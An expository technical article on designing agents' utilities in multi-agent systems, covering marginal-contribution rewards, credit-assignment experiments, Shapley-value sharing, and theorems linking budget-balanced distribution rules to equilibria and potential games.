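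The damage depends on the structure of the game. If every agent picks a single resource from the same list and delays are linear, the worst pure equilibrium improves as α rises, and its ratio falls from 4/3 towards 1. The harvesting game also avoids the damage because its equilibrium is unique at every α. The exception is Apt and Schäfer's version, which has extra equilibria where every agent earns nothing, and these persist at any α.

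### When the agents have to pay for it

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, criticise the measure for not explaining where the additional reward comes from. For a drone whose utility is a line of code, the question doesn't arise. For agents that receive real payments it does, although Apt and Schäfer had supplied part of an answer. Dividing every agent's new utility by 1 + nα makes the utilities add up to the original welfare and leaves the equilibria as they were. The agents can then fund the scheme themselves. Each keeps a share

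s = (1 + α)/(1 + nα)

of its own earnings and divides the rest equally among the others. For ten harvesters at α = 1, s is 2/11, so each gives away 82% of what it earns. A weight that sounds moderate turns out to be a steep levy.

Willis and colleagues look for the largest s at which cooperation is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. This condition is stricter than Apt and Schäfer's and rules out the stag hunts described above. For the transmitters, s can be at most three quarters.

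They also show that equal sharing can be wasteful. Suppose ten agents stand in a ring, and each can either give 3 to one neighbour or keep 1 for itself. For giving to be worthwhile under equal sharing, an agent can keep no more than a quarter of its earnings, because most of what it shares goes to agents that have no influence on it. If it shares only with the neighbour whose choice affects it, it can keep three quarters.

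This improvement requires more information and computation. The designer has to know which agents affect which others, and the general method checks n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions for n agents, which is 5,120 for ten agents and over ten million for twenty.

Targeted transfers can also assign different roles to identical agents in advance, which equal sharing cannot do. In one example, welfare is highest when exactly two of three identical agents cooperate. Equal sharing makes cooperation by any of the three possible pairs an equilibrium, but gives the agents no way to tell which two should cooperate.

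*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated the threshold by experiment, because a game lasting thousands of steps has too many strategies to list. Seven learning agents picked apples in a simulated orchard called Commons Harvest. Apples there grow back faster when more are left, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Selfish agents stripped the orchard. The researchers then lowered s in steps as the agents kept learning. The average total harvest over five runs was 208 at s = 0.46, 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29, and it levelled off as s fell further. In terms of α, the threshold lies between about ½ and ⅔.

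In the harvesting game, each increase in α recovers a little more welfare, but here most of the recovery came in a single step, perhaps because a patch either survives or does not. When the team trained new agents without the gradual steps, those at s = 0.29 did better than agents that each received an equal share of the total. The team suggests this is because a purely common reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped.

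Part of the gain may come from shrinking each agent's own reward, which this scheme also does. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tested a control on Commons Harvest that only rescaled each agent's own reward and used no information about the others. The worst-off agent ended up with more under this control than under any other method tested.

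## Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

Agents that care only about the common welfare have no reason to overuse a shared resource, but they may struggle to learn which of their own actions help. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) studied this problem in large systems with little or no central control, where each agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it high rewards. They asked which rewards would also produce high common welfare if the agents learned to obtain them, and they listed the tragedy of the commons among the failures they wanted to prevent.

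In this setting, the designer writes the agents' goals from scratch, so the agents have no interests of their own to conceal. The designer therefore doesn't need auctions or other methods for getting people to answer honestly.

### Alignment and learnability

A utility function is *aligned* with welfare (Wolpert and Tumer say "factored") if an agent that changes its action alone raises its own utility exactly when it raises welfare. If gᵢ is the utility that the designer gives agent i, this means

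gᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) > gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) exactly when W(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) > W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

A weaker condition would be that welfare rises whenever a change benefits everyone. Selfish agents already satisfy this condition if welfare is the sum of their payoffs. Rush-hour drivers, for example, satisfy it but still get stuck in traffic because each decides alone.

*Learnability* measures how strongly an agent's utility responds to its own action compared with the actions of other agents. The agent learns from the effect of its own action, and the effects of the other agents' actions are noise.

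The simplest aligned design is the *team utility*, which gives every agent the whole of W. It suits small groups, but its learnability falls as the group grows. In the harvesting game, an agent that takes xᵢ earns xᵢ(1 − T), where T is the total take, so welfare depends only on T. If a hundred agents each vary their takes at random by similar amounts, the other 99 together change an agent's team utility about ten times as much as the agent does. An agent may correctly take less and still receive a lower reward because others happened to take more.

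Tumer and Wolpert, in *A Survey of Collectives*, compare the team utility to stock options. Options align employees' interests with their company's, but usually work better in small companies, because an employee of a large one can hardly see the effect of their work on the share price.

### Subtracting what the agent cannot change

A designer can remove much of the noise by subtracting a baseline Bᵢ that depends only on what the other agents do:

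gᵢ(a) = W(a) − Bᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

If agent i switches from aᵢ to aᵢ′ while the others stay put, the baseline is the same before and after, so it cancels:

gᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − gᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = W(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

This property makes the game a potential game, with welfare W as the potential. At the combination of actions with the highest welfare, no agent can raise W by changing only its own action, so no agent can raise its own utility that way either. The optimum is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1. In a finite game, if agents improve their utilities one at a time, each move also raises welfare, and the moves end at an equilibrium.

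The best-known baseline is the welfare that the others would produce if agent i were absent and they did exactly what they are doing now. This gives the *marginal-contribution utility*

Mᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(a₋ᵢ).

Wolpert and Tumer called Mᵢ the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have become without him. Researchers who study learning agents usually call it a difference reward. When welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, Mᵢ equals the agent's own payoff minus the total payoff the others lose because of its presence. The agent therefore counts the whole externality, not just its own share.

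In the two-transmitter example, a channel delivers 4 units to a single user and 1 unit to each of two users. If both transmitters keep to their own channels, welfare is 8. Without the first transmitter it would be 4, so the first transmitter's utility is the difference, 4. If the first transmitter spreads across both channels, welfare falls to 6 and its utility to 2. If its neighbour has already spread out, the first transmitter's utility is −2 if it keeps to its own channel and −4 if it spreads out too, because the neighbour alone would have received 8. The first transmitter now does better by keeping to its own channel in both cases, whereas the original payoffs favoured spreading out.

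Even when the optimum is an equilibrium, there can be worse equilibria. Suppose a task worth 1 requires three agents and none of them is working on it. An agent that starts alone has a marginal contribution of zero, so it has no reason to start. Limiting the welfare loss at the worst equilibrium requires different utility functions.

All baselines of this kind keep the same equilibria, so the designer can choose the one that makes learning easiest. To cancel as much noise as possible, the baseline should be the best available prediction of welfare from the other agents' actions alone. That prediction is the average of W over the actions agent i might have taken. If pᵢ(b) is the probability that it takes action b, the utility becomes

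Aᵢ(a) = W(a) − the sum, over all its actions b, of pᵢ(b) × W(b, a₋ᵢ).

Wolpert and Tumer named this the Aristocrat Utility in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, because it compares what an agent did with its own average. They showed that, under some approximations, it is the most learnable utility of this form.

The formula for the Aristocrat Utility is circular because it uses the probabilities of the agent's own actions, which change once the agent starts to pursue that utility. One shortcut is to compare the agent's actual action with a fixed, typical one instead.

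### Every division of the harvest is an equilibrium

In the harvesting game, an agent's presence lowers the value of each unit the others hold by xᵢ. If they hold T₋ᵢ in total, its marginal contribution is

Mᵢ = xᵢ(1 − T) − xᵢT₋ᵢ.

An extra unit is now worth 1 − 2T to the agent, the same as it is worth to the group. Agents therefore want to take more when T is below ½, and those that hold anything want to take less when T is above ½. The equilibria are all the combinations in which T = ½, and all are optimal. The price of anarchy in this game is therefore also 1, for any number of agents. With the original payoffs, ten agents obtained 33% of the best possible welfare and a hundred obtained 4%.

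Rewarding agents for their marginal contributions also makes learning easier. When a hundred agents are at the selfish equilibrium, an extra unit taken by another agent lowers an agent's team utility by 0.98 but its marginal contribution by only 0.02. An extra unit it takes itself lowers either one by 0.98, so with marginal contributions the signal is equally strong but has about fifty times less noise from other agents. This advantage disappears only once the total taken differs from ½ by less than one agent's take, when almost no welfare remains to be gained.

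However, the equilibrium condition does not determine how much each agent gets. At T = ½, an agent that takes a little more reduces welfare slightly, whether it holds half of the resource or none. An agent with nothing therefore has no reason to take anything. The table shows three equilibria for two agents, all with the maximum welfare of 0.25.

| Amounts taken | Original payoffs | Marginal contributions | Sum of marginal contributions |
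|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.0625 and 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.16 and 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 and 0 | 0.25 and 0 | 0.25 and 0 | 0.25 |

Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on how they adjust. Suppose ten agents start at the selfish equilibrium, taking 0.091 each, and take turns moving to their best take. The first four drop to zero because the others already take more than half of the resource. The fifth halves its take, and the last five don't change theirs. If the ten instead cut back together in small equal steps, they stop at 0.05 each. A designer who cares about fairness has to add a way to select among these outcomes.

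The agents' marginal contributions need not add up to the welfare, as the last column of the table shows. Two agents with equal takes produce a welfare of 0.25, but their marginal contributions add up to only half of that. With ten equal agents, the sum is a tenth of the welfare. In other games the sum is too large. If two agents are both indispensable to a task worth 1, each contributes 1 and the sum is 2. The mismatch is harmless when the utilities are only numbers in a program. A designer who wants to divide the actual proceeds among the agents needs a different rule, one with budget balance, meaning that the shares add up to the proceeds.

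### A bar with seven nights

One early test used a problem by the economist Brian Arthur about a bar that people enjoy only when it is not too crowded. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, simulated 168 agents that each had to pick one night of the week. A night with y guests contributed

y × e^(−y/6)

to welfare, which is highest when six agents attend. Forty-two agents would have filled all seven nights ideally, so the bar had four times too many customers and nobody could stay at home.

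Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for every night and corrected it after each visit. It chose nights at random, favouring those with high estimates, and experimented less over time. The researchers compared three rewards over 50 runs: an equal share of the night's welfare for each guest, the team utility, and the agent's marginal contribution.

In the best arrangement, six nights have six guests each and the remaining 132 agents crowd into the seventh, which yields a welfare of 13.24. This arrangement is unstable with equal shares, because an agent on the crowded night earns almost nothing but would earn 0.31 by moving to a night with six guests. Agents keep moving until each night has about 24, and welfare drops to about 3.1. With marginal contributions, the same move would lower both welfare and the agent's reward by 0.03, so the agent stays where it is.

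The simulated agents behaved accordingly. In a typical case, average welfare after 2,000 weeks was 3.25 with equal shares, 6.01 with the team utility and 13.05 with marginal contributions. Agents with the team utility took 6,500 weeks to reach the optimum, more than 30 times as long as agents with marginal contributions. In an easier version, where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, which was still five times as long as agents with marginal contributions. The team utility worked well with few agents, but its performance got worse as the researchers added more.

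The marginal contribution was also easier to compute than the team utility, because an agent needed to know only the attendance on its own night, not on all seven. The problem suited the method well, because the agents affected one another only through crowding. The optimum put 132 of the 168 agents on one overcrowded night, which doesn't matter if the agents are parts of a machine but would be a problem if they were customers.

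### Routing packets

Conventional routers send each packet along its fastest path, ignoring the delay this causes other packets. Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, in *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, compared this with routing based on marginal contributions. They simulated two small networks under light, medium and heavy traffic, with 50 runs for each combination. In the marginal-contribution method, all decisions about packets for the same destination shared one utility to minimize, the total delay in the network minus the delay that would remain without those packets. Each packet carried a running sum of these differences along its path, and the destination sent the result back to the routers involved.

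When both kinds of router knew the recent load everywhere, shortest-path routing was between 9% and 18% slower than routing by marginal contribution. On the second network under medium traffic, for example, the average delay was 4.37 with shortest paths and 3.96 with marginal contributions. A third group of routers, which had to learn the effects of their choices from local observations, was also faster than the shortest-path routers in all six cases. It closed between a fifth and almost half of the gap between the two fully informed kinds. But these routers chose at random between the path they had learned to prefer and the path a fully informed shortest-path router would have taken, so the experiment doesn't show how routers with only local information would have performed.

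Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, studied networks where adding a link makes everyone worse off. In their road example, six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each trip costs 83. After a shortcut is added between the routes, the equilibrium has two drivers on each old route and two on the shortcut, and each trip costs 92.

Rewarding drivers for their marginal contributions removes the reason to take the shortcut. The first driver to use it would cut its own cost from 83 to 81 but raise the others' costs by 28 in total. Because its reward includes that increase, the driver stays on the old route, and the shortcut remains empty. In the network simulations, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with shortest-path routing than with a learning version of this design, which almost always avoided the paradox.

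### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline doesn't change the equilibria, but it can greatly affect learning. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer returned to the bar problem with 60 agents and 20 runs, and let the agents attend between one and six nights a week. They compared the team utility with utilities based on three baselines, in which the agent stayed at home, came every night, or counted as the same fraction of a guest each night. These baselines were used only in the calculation, and no agent could choose them as actions.

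The even spread, a rough approximation to the Aristocrat Utility, did best across the six versions of the problem. The stay-at-home baseline came fairly close, but its performance fell slightly as agents attended more nights, while the team utility's performance fell much more steeply. The every-night baseline did poorly when agents attended only a few nights, but matched the even spread when they attended six, where those two baselines are almost the same.

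The harvesting game shows why a typical action makes a good baseline. Suppose an agent that usually takes 0.05 takes 0.06. If the baseline is its absence, an extra unit taken by another agent lowers its utility by 0.12. If the baseline is its usual take, the loss is only 0.02, because the extra unit does nearly the same harm in both situations being compared. But using the typical action as the baseline requires more information. When agents in the bar did so, they had to know the attendance on all seven nights.

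A poor baseline can also destroy alignment. Wolpert and Tumer compute the welfare without an agent by deleting its actions from the record of what happened, without working out how the other agents would have reacted. This takes little computation and requires no model of the whole system, but the designer has to delete everything the agent's choice influenced.

Wolpert and Tumer built a case in which this goes wrong. Each leader picks a night, and two followers always copy it. Suppose a group is worth 1 if it attends on night 1 and 0 if it attends on night 0, so the leader should pick night 1. If the calculation moves the leader and both followers to night 0, the leader earns 1 − 0 = 1 for the right choice. But if it moves only the leader, the followers stay on night 1. This split can never happen, yet the welfare formula still gives it a value, say 2. The leader then earns 1 − 2 = −1 for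 the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, so it learns to pick night 0. Wolpert and Tumer's remedy was to track which agents' actions vary together and correct the list of agents to move while the system runs.

Tasks that require several agents at once pose a different problem. In the earlier example of a task for three, a lone agent earns nothing for starting, even though starting would be useful if others joined. D++, a method from 2016, adds imaginary copies of the agent and rewards it for what the copies would achieve together, which gives the first agent a reason to start.

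### Measuring or estimating what did not happen

Calculating an agent's marginal contribution requires knowing the welfare in a situation that did not occur. In the harvesting game and the bar problem, a formula gives this value. Without a formula, a designer who has a simulator can run it again without the agent, as Kagan Tumer and Adrian Agogino did for air traffic in 2007. This takes an extra run for each agent, and many systems cannot return to an earlier state.

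Researchers therefore often train a neural network, called a critic, to estimate how well the team will do after each action an agent might take. In COMA, a widely used method from 2018, the agent's reward signal is the critic's estimate for the action it took minus a weighted average of the estimates for all its possible actions. The weights are the agent's probabilities of choosing each action. This is the Aristocrat Utility with estimates in place of true welfare and probabilities that follow the agent's current behavior.

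*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tests how much is lost by estimating each agent's contribution instead of measuring it. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a simulated fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The simulator can replay any moment with the same random events, so it measures exactly how much burning an agent's work prevented in a given step. Because the agents all have the same goal, the experiment separates learnability from conflicts of interest.

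Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each of four rewards and tested them on thirty new fires. The score is the average burning time per cell, with a cap, so lower is better.

| Reward | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% |
| Reward for any work next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Measured marginal contribution | 20.9% |
| Critic's estimate, in the style of COMA | 27.0% |

Rewarding agents for their measured contribution beat the team reward in all eight pairs of runs with matched random seeds. It also beat the reward for work next to the fire, which credits two agents for treating the same cell and credits work that saves nothing. With two rule changes that made the task more realistic, its lead over the team reward grew to about ten percentage points.

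Both versions of a step had to replay the same random events. When the fire spread independently in each, the variance of the measured contribution was 934 times as large, and almost half of the measurements were negative, as if the agents' work had fed the fire. Each measurement is limited to a single step, so an agent building a firebreak earns nothing at that moment for the burning it will prevent later.

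The critic's estimates worked no better than the team reward, even though four of the critics that Moghaddasi examined predicted the team's results very well. Their estimates of individual contributions were 9 to 42 times too large, and each critic ranked the twenty possible actions in almost the same order for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Chance events affect a fire far more than any one action does, so a critic can predict the outcome accurately while misjudging the small differences between actions. Its training data also includes only the result of the action taken, not what would have happened under the other nineteen.

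The size of the error may not have held these agents back, because the training method rescales the estimates. Half of the agents trained this way also got stuck repeating a fixed behavior, but preventing this did not help. It is unclear whether the critics ranked each agent's actions correctly, because even 256 replays per action gave results too noisy to tell.

Language models make it easier to return to an earlier moment, because the text so far records the state of the conversation. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models on mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, wrote reasoning that the other, the Solver, used to produce the answer. The Thinker's reward depended on how much better the joint answer was than the Solver's answer without help. The Solver could not be rewarded the same way,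 because without it there would be no answer to score. Its reward combined the results of the joint and solo attempts.

Compared with a shared reward, this raised the number of correct answers on a 500-problem test by 5 to 11 for all four models. On a shorter test, three models improved by 10 to 15 percentage points and the fourth fell by 12.5. With another training algorithm, one of two models did worse on the 500 problems. The gains are small and uneven, and part of them may come from the extra computation used for the solo attempts, since the pairs with the shared reward got no equivalent computation.

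Removing an agent can also put the rest of the system in a situation it has never encountered. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which regional agents pass their findings to another agent that writes the final report. The researchers measured a regional agent's contribution by having the report rewritten without its findings and comparing the quality of the two versions. The difference depended partly on how well the writing agent handled an incomplete set of findings, which it had not learned to do. A regional agent could therefore earn a high reward because the writing agent does badly without its usual input, even if the regional agent's findings added little.

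## Dividing the welfare among the agents and guaranteeing an equilibrium

Marginal contributions need not add up to the welfare, so a designer who has real proceeds to distribute can instead look for a rule that divides all of the welfare among the agents and still lets them reach an equilibrium.

### A rule for each resource

Gopalakrishnan (2013), in *Characterizing distribution rules for cost sharing games*, gives the example of graduate students who choose which of their research group's projects to work on. Each project earns a reward that depends on who joins it, and the group needs a rule for dividing the rewards. The combinations of projects open to each student depend on the student's background and how many projects they can handle at once.

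More generally, each agent picks one or more resources from those open to it. If Sᵣ is the set of agents using resource r, that resource produces a welfare of Wᵣ(Sᵣ), and the total is

W(a) = the sum of Wᵣ(Sᵣ) over all resources r.

The welfare of a resource here may depend on which agents use it, whereas in a congestion game only their number matters. A *distribution rule* fᵣ gives agent i a share fᵣ(i, Sᵣ) of the welfare at each resource r it uses, and the agent's utility is the sum of its shares. For resources that cost money to run, the welfare and the shares are negative.

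Designers usually want the rule to be local and scalable. A local rule bases an agent's share at a resource only on which agents use that resource, and gives nothing to agents that don't use it. A scalable rule is the same for all resources with the same welfare function, whatever other options the agents have. Engineers can then add agents or resources without redesigning everyone's utilities.

The rule is budget-balanced if the shares at each resource add up exactly to its welfare, whoever the users are. A university that charges its departments for a shared computer needs this property, because the charges have to cover the bill. A platform that pays its agents out of their joint earnings needs it too.

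Giving every agent an equal share of the total welfare, W/n, balances the budget and, like the team utility, makes every optimum an equilibrium. But an agent's utility then depends on resources it never uses. Marden and Wierman, in *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage*, note that each agent would have to know the choices of all the others, which is usually impractical, so they looked for local rules.

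### A resource that counts only once

Suppose two agents each choose one of two resources, worth 1 and 0.4. A resource's value counts once however many agents use it, just as one camera can watch an area as well as two can. Welfare is highest, at 1.4, when the agents choose different resources. The table shows what the agents receive if they divide each resource's welfare equally, and if each gets its marginal contribution, which is the welfare with the agent present minus the welfare without it.

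| | Welfare | Equal shares | Marginal contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the large resource | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| One on each | 1.4 | 1 and 0.4 | 1 and 0.4 |
| Both on the small resource | 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 |

With equal shares, an agent alone on the small resource gets 0.4 but would get 0.5 by joining the other agent on the large one. Both agents therefore choose the large resource, and the group loses 0.4. This is the only equilibrium, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1/1.4, or about 71%.

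When each agent's utility is its marginal contribution to the welfare, an agent that joins the other on the large resource adds nothing and receives nothing, so it prefers the small one. Having one agent on each resource is therefore stable, and in this case the utilities add up to the welfare. If both agents started on the large resource, however, each would receive nothing even though the welfare would be 1.

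Unequal shares can also repair this game while keeping the budget balanced. If one agent has twice the weight of the other, they get ⅔ and ⅓ when they share the large resource. The agent with ⅓ then moves to the other resource, where it gets 0.4, so the only equilibrium has the agents on different resources.

### When the agents are not interchangeable

When a resource's welfare depends on which agents use it, unlike in the last example, equal sharing may leave the agents without any equilibrium. In an example by Marden and Wierman, resource A yields 6 whenever agent 1 uses it, whether or not agent 2 does too, but only 4 if agent 2 uses it alone. Resource B yields 5 for agent 1 alone, 1 for agent 2 alone and 10 for both together. The table gives agent 1's utility first in each pair. The last two columns show the utilities in the same game under other rules.

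| Agent 1, agent 2 | Welfare | Equal shares | Shapley values | Marginal contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 0 |
| A, B | 7 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| B, A | 9 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| B, B | 10 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 9, 5 |

Suppose both agents start on A and the agents on a resource share its welfare equally. Agent 1 moves to B, which raises its utility from 3 to 5. Agent 2 follows, because it gets 5 on B instead of 4 on A. Agent 1 then returns to A, where it gets 6 alone instead of 5. Agent 2 follows again, because it gets 3 on A instead of 1 on B. Both agents are now back on A, so the cycle repeats forever.

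Proportional shares, which give each agent a fixed weight and divide the welfare in proportion to the weights, can stop this cycle. If agent 1 has twice the weight of agent 2, agent 1 settles on B and agent 2 on A. But the cycle persists whenever agent 1's share is below 60%. In a mirror image of the game, where the agents exchange roles, it persists whenever agent 2's share is below 60%. The agents cannot both have 60%, so whatever the weights, at least one of the games has no equilibrium.

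### The Shapley value

The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different division in 1953. If the agents using a resource arrive one at a time, each adds some amount of welfare on arrival. An agent's *Shapley value* is the average of the amount it adds over all possible orders of arrival.

On resource B, if agent 1 arrives first, it adds 5 and agent 2 adds 5. If agent 2 arrives first, it adds 1 and agent 1 adds 9. The averages are 7 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2. The amounts add up to 10 in either order, so the averages do too, which is why the Shapley value is always budget-balanced.

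For a set S of s users, the formula is

Shᵢ(S) = the sum, over all groups T of users without i, of [t!(s − t − 1)!/s!] × [W(T and i) − W(T)],

where t is the number of agents in T. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of T arrive before agent i.

With Shapley values, the agents in the table settle with agent 1 on B and agent 2 on A. The Shapley value always produces a potential game, so no such cycle can occur. In this game, the potential is 8 when both use A, 7 when agent 1 is on A and agent 2 on B, 9 at the equilibrium and 8 when both use B. But welfare is 9 at the equilibrium and 10 when both use B. This optimum is unstable because agent 2 gets 3 there and would get 4 by switching to A. Using marginal contributions as utilities makes the optimum stable, but the utilities then add up to 14, which exceeds the welfare of 10.

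In the harvesting game, where an agent that takes xᵢ earns xᵢ(1 − T) and T is the total take, the original payoffs are already the Shapley values. Two agents together produce 2xᵢxⱼ less than the sum of what each would produce alone. The Shapley value subtracts half of that loss from each agent's payoff, while the marginal contribution subtracts all of it from each. Subtracting agent i's half of the loss for every other agent from what it would produce alone leaves exactly xᵢ(1 − T). Shapley sharing would therefore leave the tragedy of the commons as severe as before, with ten agents obtaining only 33% of the best welfare despite an equilibrium and a balanced budget.

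The Shapley value can also take a long time to compute, because an agent that shares a resource needs to know the welfare of every possible group of the resource's users. For 10 users, that is 1,024 groups, and for 40 it is over a trillion. Computing an agent's marginal contribution requires only two values, the welfare with the agent and the welfare without it.

The Shapley value is easier to compute in some special cases. If the users are interchangeable, each gets an equal share. If 100 users are of two types, 50 of each, only the number of each type in a coalition matters, which leaves 51 × 51 = 2,601 combinations to consider.

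| Rule | Pure equilibrium in every game? | Budget-balanced? | Can the optimum fail to be an equilibrium? | Welfare values needed for one share, with k users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | No, unless only the number of users matters | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Proportional shares | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 2ᵏ |
| Marginal contribution | Yes | No | No | 2 |

The guarantee for the Shapley value assumes that agents care only about their shares. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), Shapley sharing may leave no pure equilibrium when agents also have private costs of taking part and payments must stay within a budget.

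### Why other rules fail

*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) proves that few, if any, rules guarantee an equilibrium as reliably as the Shapley value and are as easy to compute as equal sharing.

Their theorem relies on breaking a welfare function into the effects of groups of agents. On resource B, agent 1 alone produces 5 and agent 2 alone produces 1. They would produce 6 together if they did not affect each other, but they produce 10, so the pair has an effect of +4. On A, their separate values of 6 and 4 add up to 10, but together they produce 6, so the pair has an effect of −4. With more agents, groups of three or more can have further effects that appear only when all their members are present.

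The Shapley value divides each such effect equally among the members of the group. A *weighted* Shapley value divides it in proportion to fixed weights. A *generalised weighted* Shapley value also lets the designer rank the agents in priority classes, so that only the group members in the highest class share the effect.

The theorem covers all games whose resources have welfare functions from a fixed set, whatever choices the agents have. A local, scalable rule guarantees a pure equilibrium in all these games if and only if its shares are generalised weighted Shapley values of some welfare function, with the same weights and classes at every resource.

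That welfare function is the total that the agents receive, which equals the real welfare if the rule is budget-balanced. Marginal contributions satisfy the theorem with a welfare function that differs from the real one. On resource B, they give the agents 9 and 5, which are the Shapley values of a fictitious resource that yields 14 instead of 10 when both agents use it.

Earlier work had shown only that budget-balanced rules must take this form for some worst-case welfare function. A designer who knew the actual welfare functions might still have found a different rule that guaranteed an equilibrium. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues showed that the rule must take this form whatever the welfare functions are, even without budget balance.

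Most of the proof consists of games without an equilibrium, one for each way a rule can depart from the required form. In the simplest, two agents produce nothing, alone or together, but the rule takes 1 from the first agent and gives it to the second whenever they meet. The shares add up to zero, so the budget balances. But if each agent must choose one of two such resources, there is no equilibrium, because the first agent always moves away and the second always follows, like the transmitter and the jammer. A rule that guarantees an equilibrium must therefore give every member of a group a share of zero when the group produces nothing. Similar games show that an agent which adds nothing to any group must receive nothing, and that its presence must not change the other agents' shares.

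Equal sharing fails on the resources A and B for a similar reason. When both agents use A, agent 1's share falls from 6 to 3 and agent 2's from 4 to 3. When both use B, agent 1's share stays at 5 and agent 2's rises from 1 to 5. Over the two resources, meeting lowers agent 1's total by 3 and raises agent 2's by 3, so agent 1 has a reason to avoid agent 2, and agent 2 has a reason to follow agent 1. The Shapley value splits each pair effect evenly between the agents, so neither can gain from a meeting while the other loses.

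The remaining steps show that the split has to be consistent. If two agents divide the effect of one group in the ratio 2 to 1, they must use the same ratio in every other group they both belong to. The ratios for different pairs must also agree. If agent 1 counts twice as much as agent 2, and agent 2 twice as much as agent 3, then agent 1 must count four times as much as agent 3. If either condition fails, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues can construct a game in which the agents keep changing their choices and never reach an equilibrium. Ratios that meet both conditions come from a single set of weights, with priority classes where some agents get nothing.

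All rules of this form produce potential games or close variants, in which the potential rises with an agent's utility but not necessarily by the same amount. This is surprising, because potential games are only a small part of the games that have a pure equilibrium. A designer who wants to guarantee a pure equilibrium in every game gains nothing by looking beyond them. Agents in potential games can also use many known procedures to find an equilibrium.

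The same analysis also shows how to reduce the computation each agent must do. Every generalised weighted Shapley value is also a weighted marginal contribution for some other welfare function. On resource B, replace the joint welfare of 10 with 8, which halves the pair effect. The marginal contributions are then 8 − 1 = 7 and 8 − 5 = 3, exactly the Shapley values for the original resource. Calculating the substitute function takes as much work as before, but it only has to be done once. Each agent then needs only two values of that function to find its share.

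### Cheaper rules for special cases

The theorem concerns rules that must work in every game with the given resources. A designer who knows more about the agents' choices may have other options. Marden and Wierman found such options for sensors that each watch one sector of an area. Sensor i detects an event in its sector with probability pᵢ. The welfare of a sector is its value times the probability that at least one of its sensors detects the event.

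Dividing this welfare in proportion to the sensors' detection probabilities guarantees an equilibrium. For example, if two sensors with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 watch a sector worth 1, together they detect an event with a probability of 0.9 and receive about 0.55 and 0.35. The calculation stays simple with a hundred sensors.

The proof builds the equilibrium by having the sensors choose in turn, from most to least reliable, with each picking the best sector given the choices already made. When two sensors share a sector, the more reliable one never loses a larger proportion of its reward than the less reliable one. In the example above, both lose about 31% of what they would earn alone. So if the less reliable sensor still finds it worthwhile to join, the more reliable one has no reason to leave. Proportional sharing does not guarantee this on resources A and B, where sharing a resource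 can make it much more valuable for one agent but not for the other.

Marden and Wierman also simulated 100 identical sensors, each with a detection probability of 0.25, in an area with 25 sectors of random value. The sensors in each sector split its welfare equally, which gave each its Shapley value because they were identical. They settled at an equilibrium with a welfare of 11.46, about 89% of the optimum of 12.81. Some welfare was lost because sensors crowded into valuable sectors where they added less than they would have elsewhere.

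### A balanced budget can rule out the optimum

Choosing the right weights made the split stable for the resources worth 1 and 0.4, but no budget-balanced rule can guarantee that the optimum is an equilibrium. Marden and Wierman (2009) proved this in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control*. Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, state the result for rules that are local, scalable and budget-balanced.

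We can see why with two agents and two resources, one worth 1 and the other worth 0.4. When both agents use the larger resource, budget balance makes their shares add up to 1, so at least one of them gets 0.5 or more. Suppose that this agent can use either resource, while the other can use only the larger one. Total welfare is highest when the first agent takes the smaller resource, where it gets 0.4. But it would get at least 0.5 by joining the other agent, so the optimum is not an equilibrium.

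All three conditions matter. A rule that considered the agents' options could give the first agent a smaller share of the large resource because that agent has an alternative, but the rule would not be scalable. A non-local rule could divide the total welfare equally, giving each agent 0.7 at the optimum and 0.5 if they crowded together. Without budget balance, the designer could use marginal contributions.

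The loss grows with the number of agents. Suppose ten agents choose among one resource worth 1 and nine worth 0.09 each, and those on the same resource share its value equally. An agent on a small resource can always get at least 0.1 by joining the large one, so all ten end up there with a total welfare of 1. One agent on each resource would have produced 1.81. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report that changing the weights cannot always avoid this problem. For one welfare function with diminishing returns, every choice of weights leaves some game in which even the best equilibrium yields only half of the optimum.

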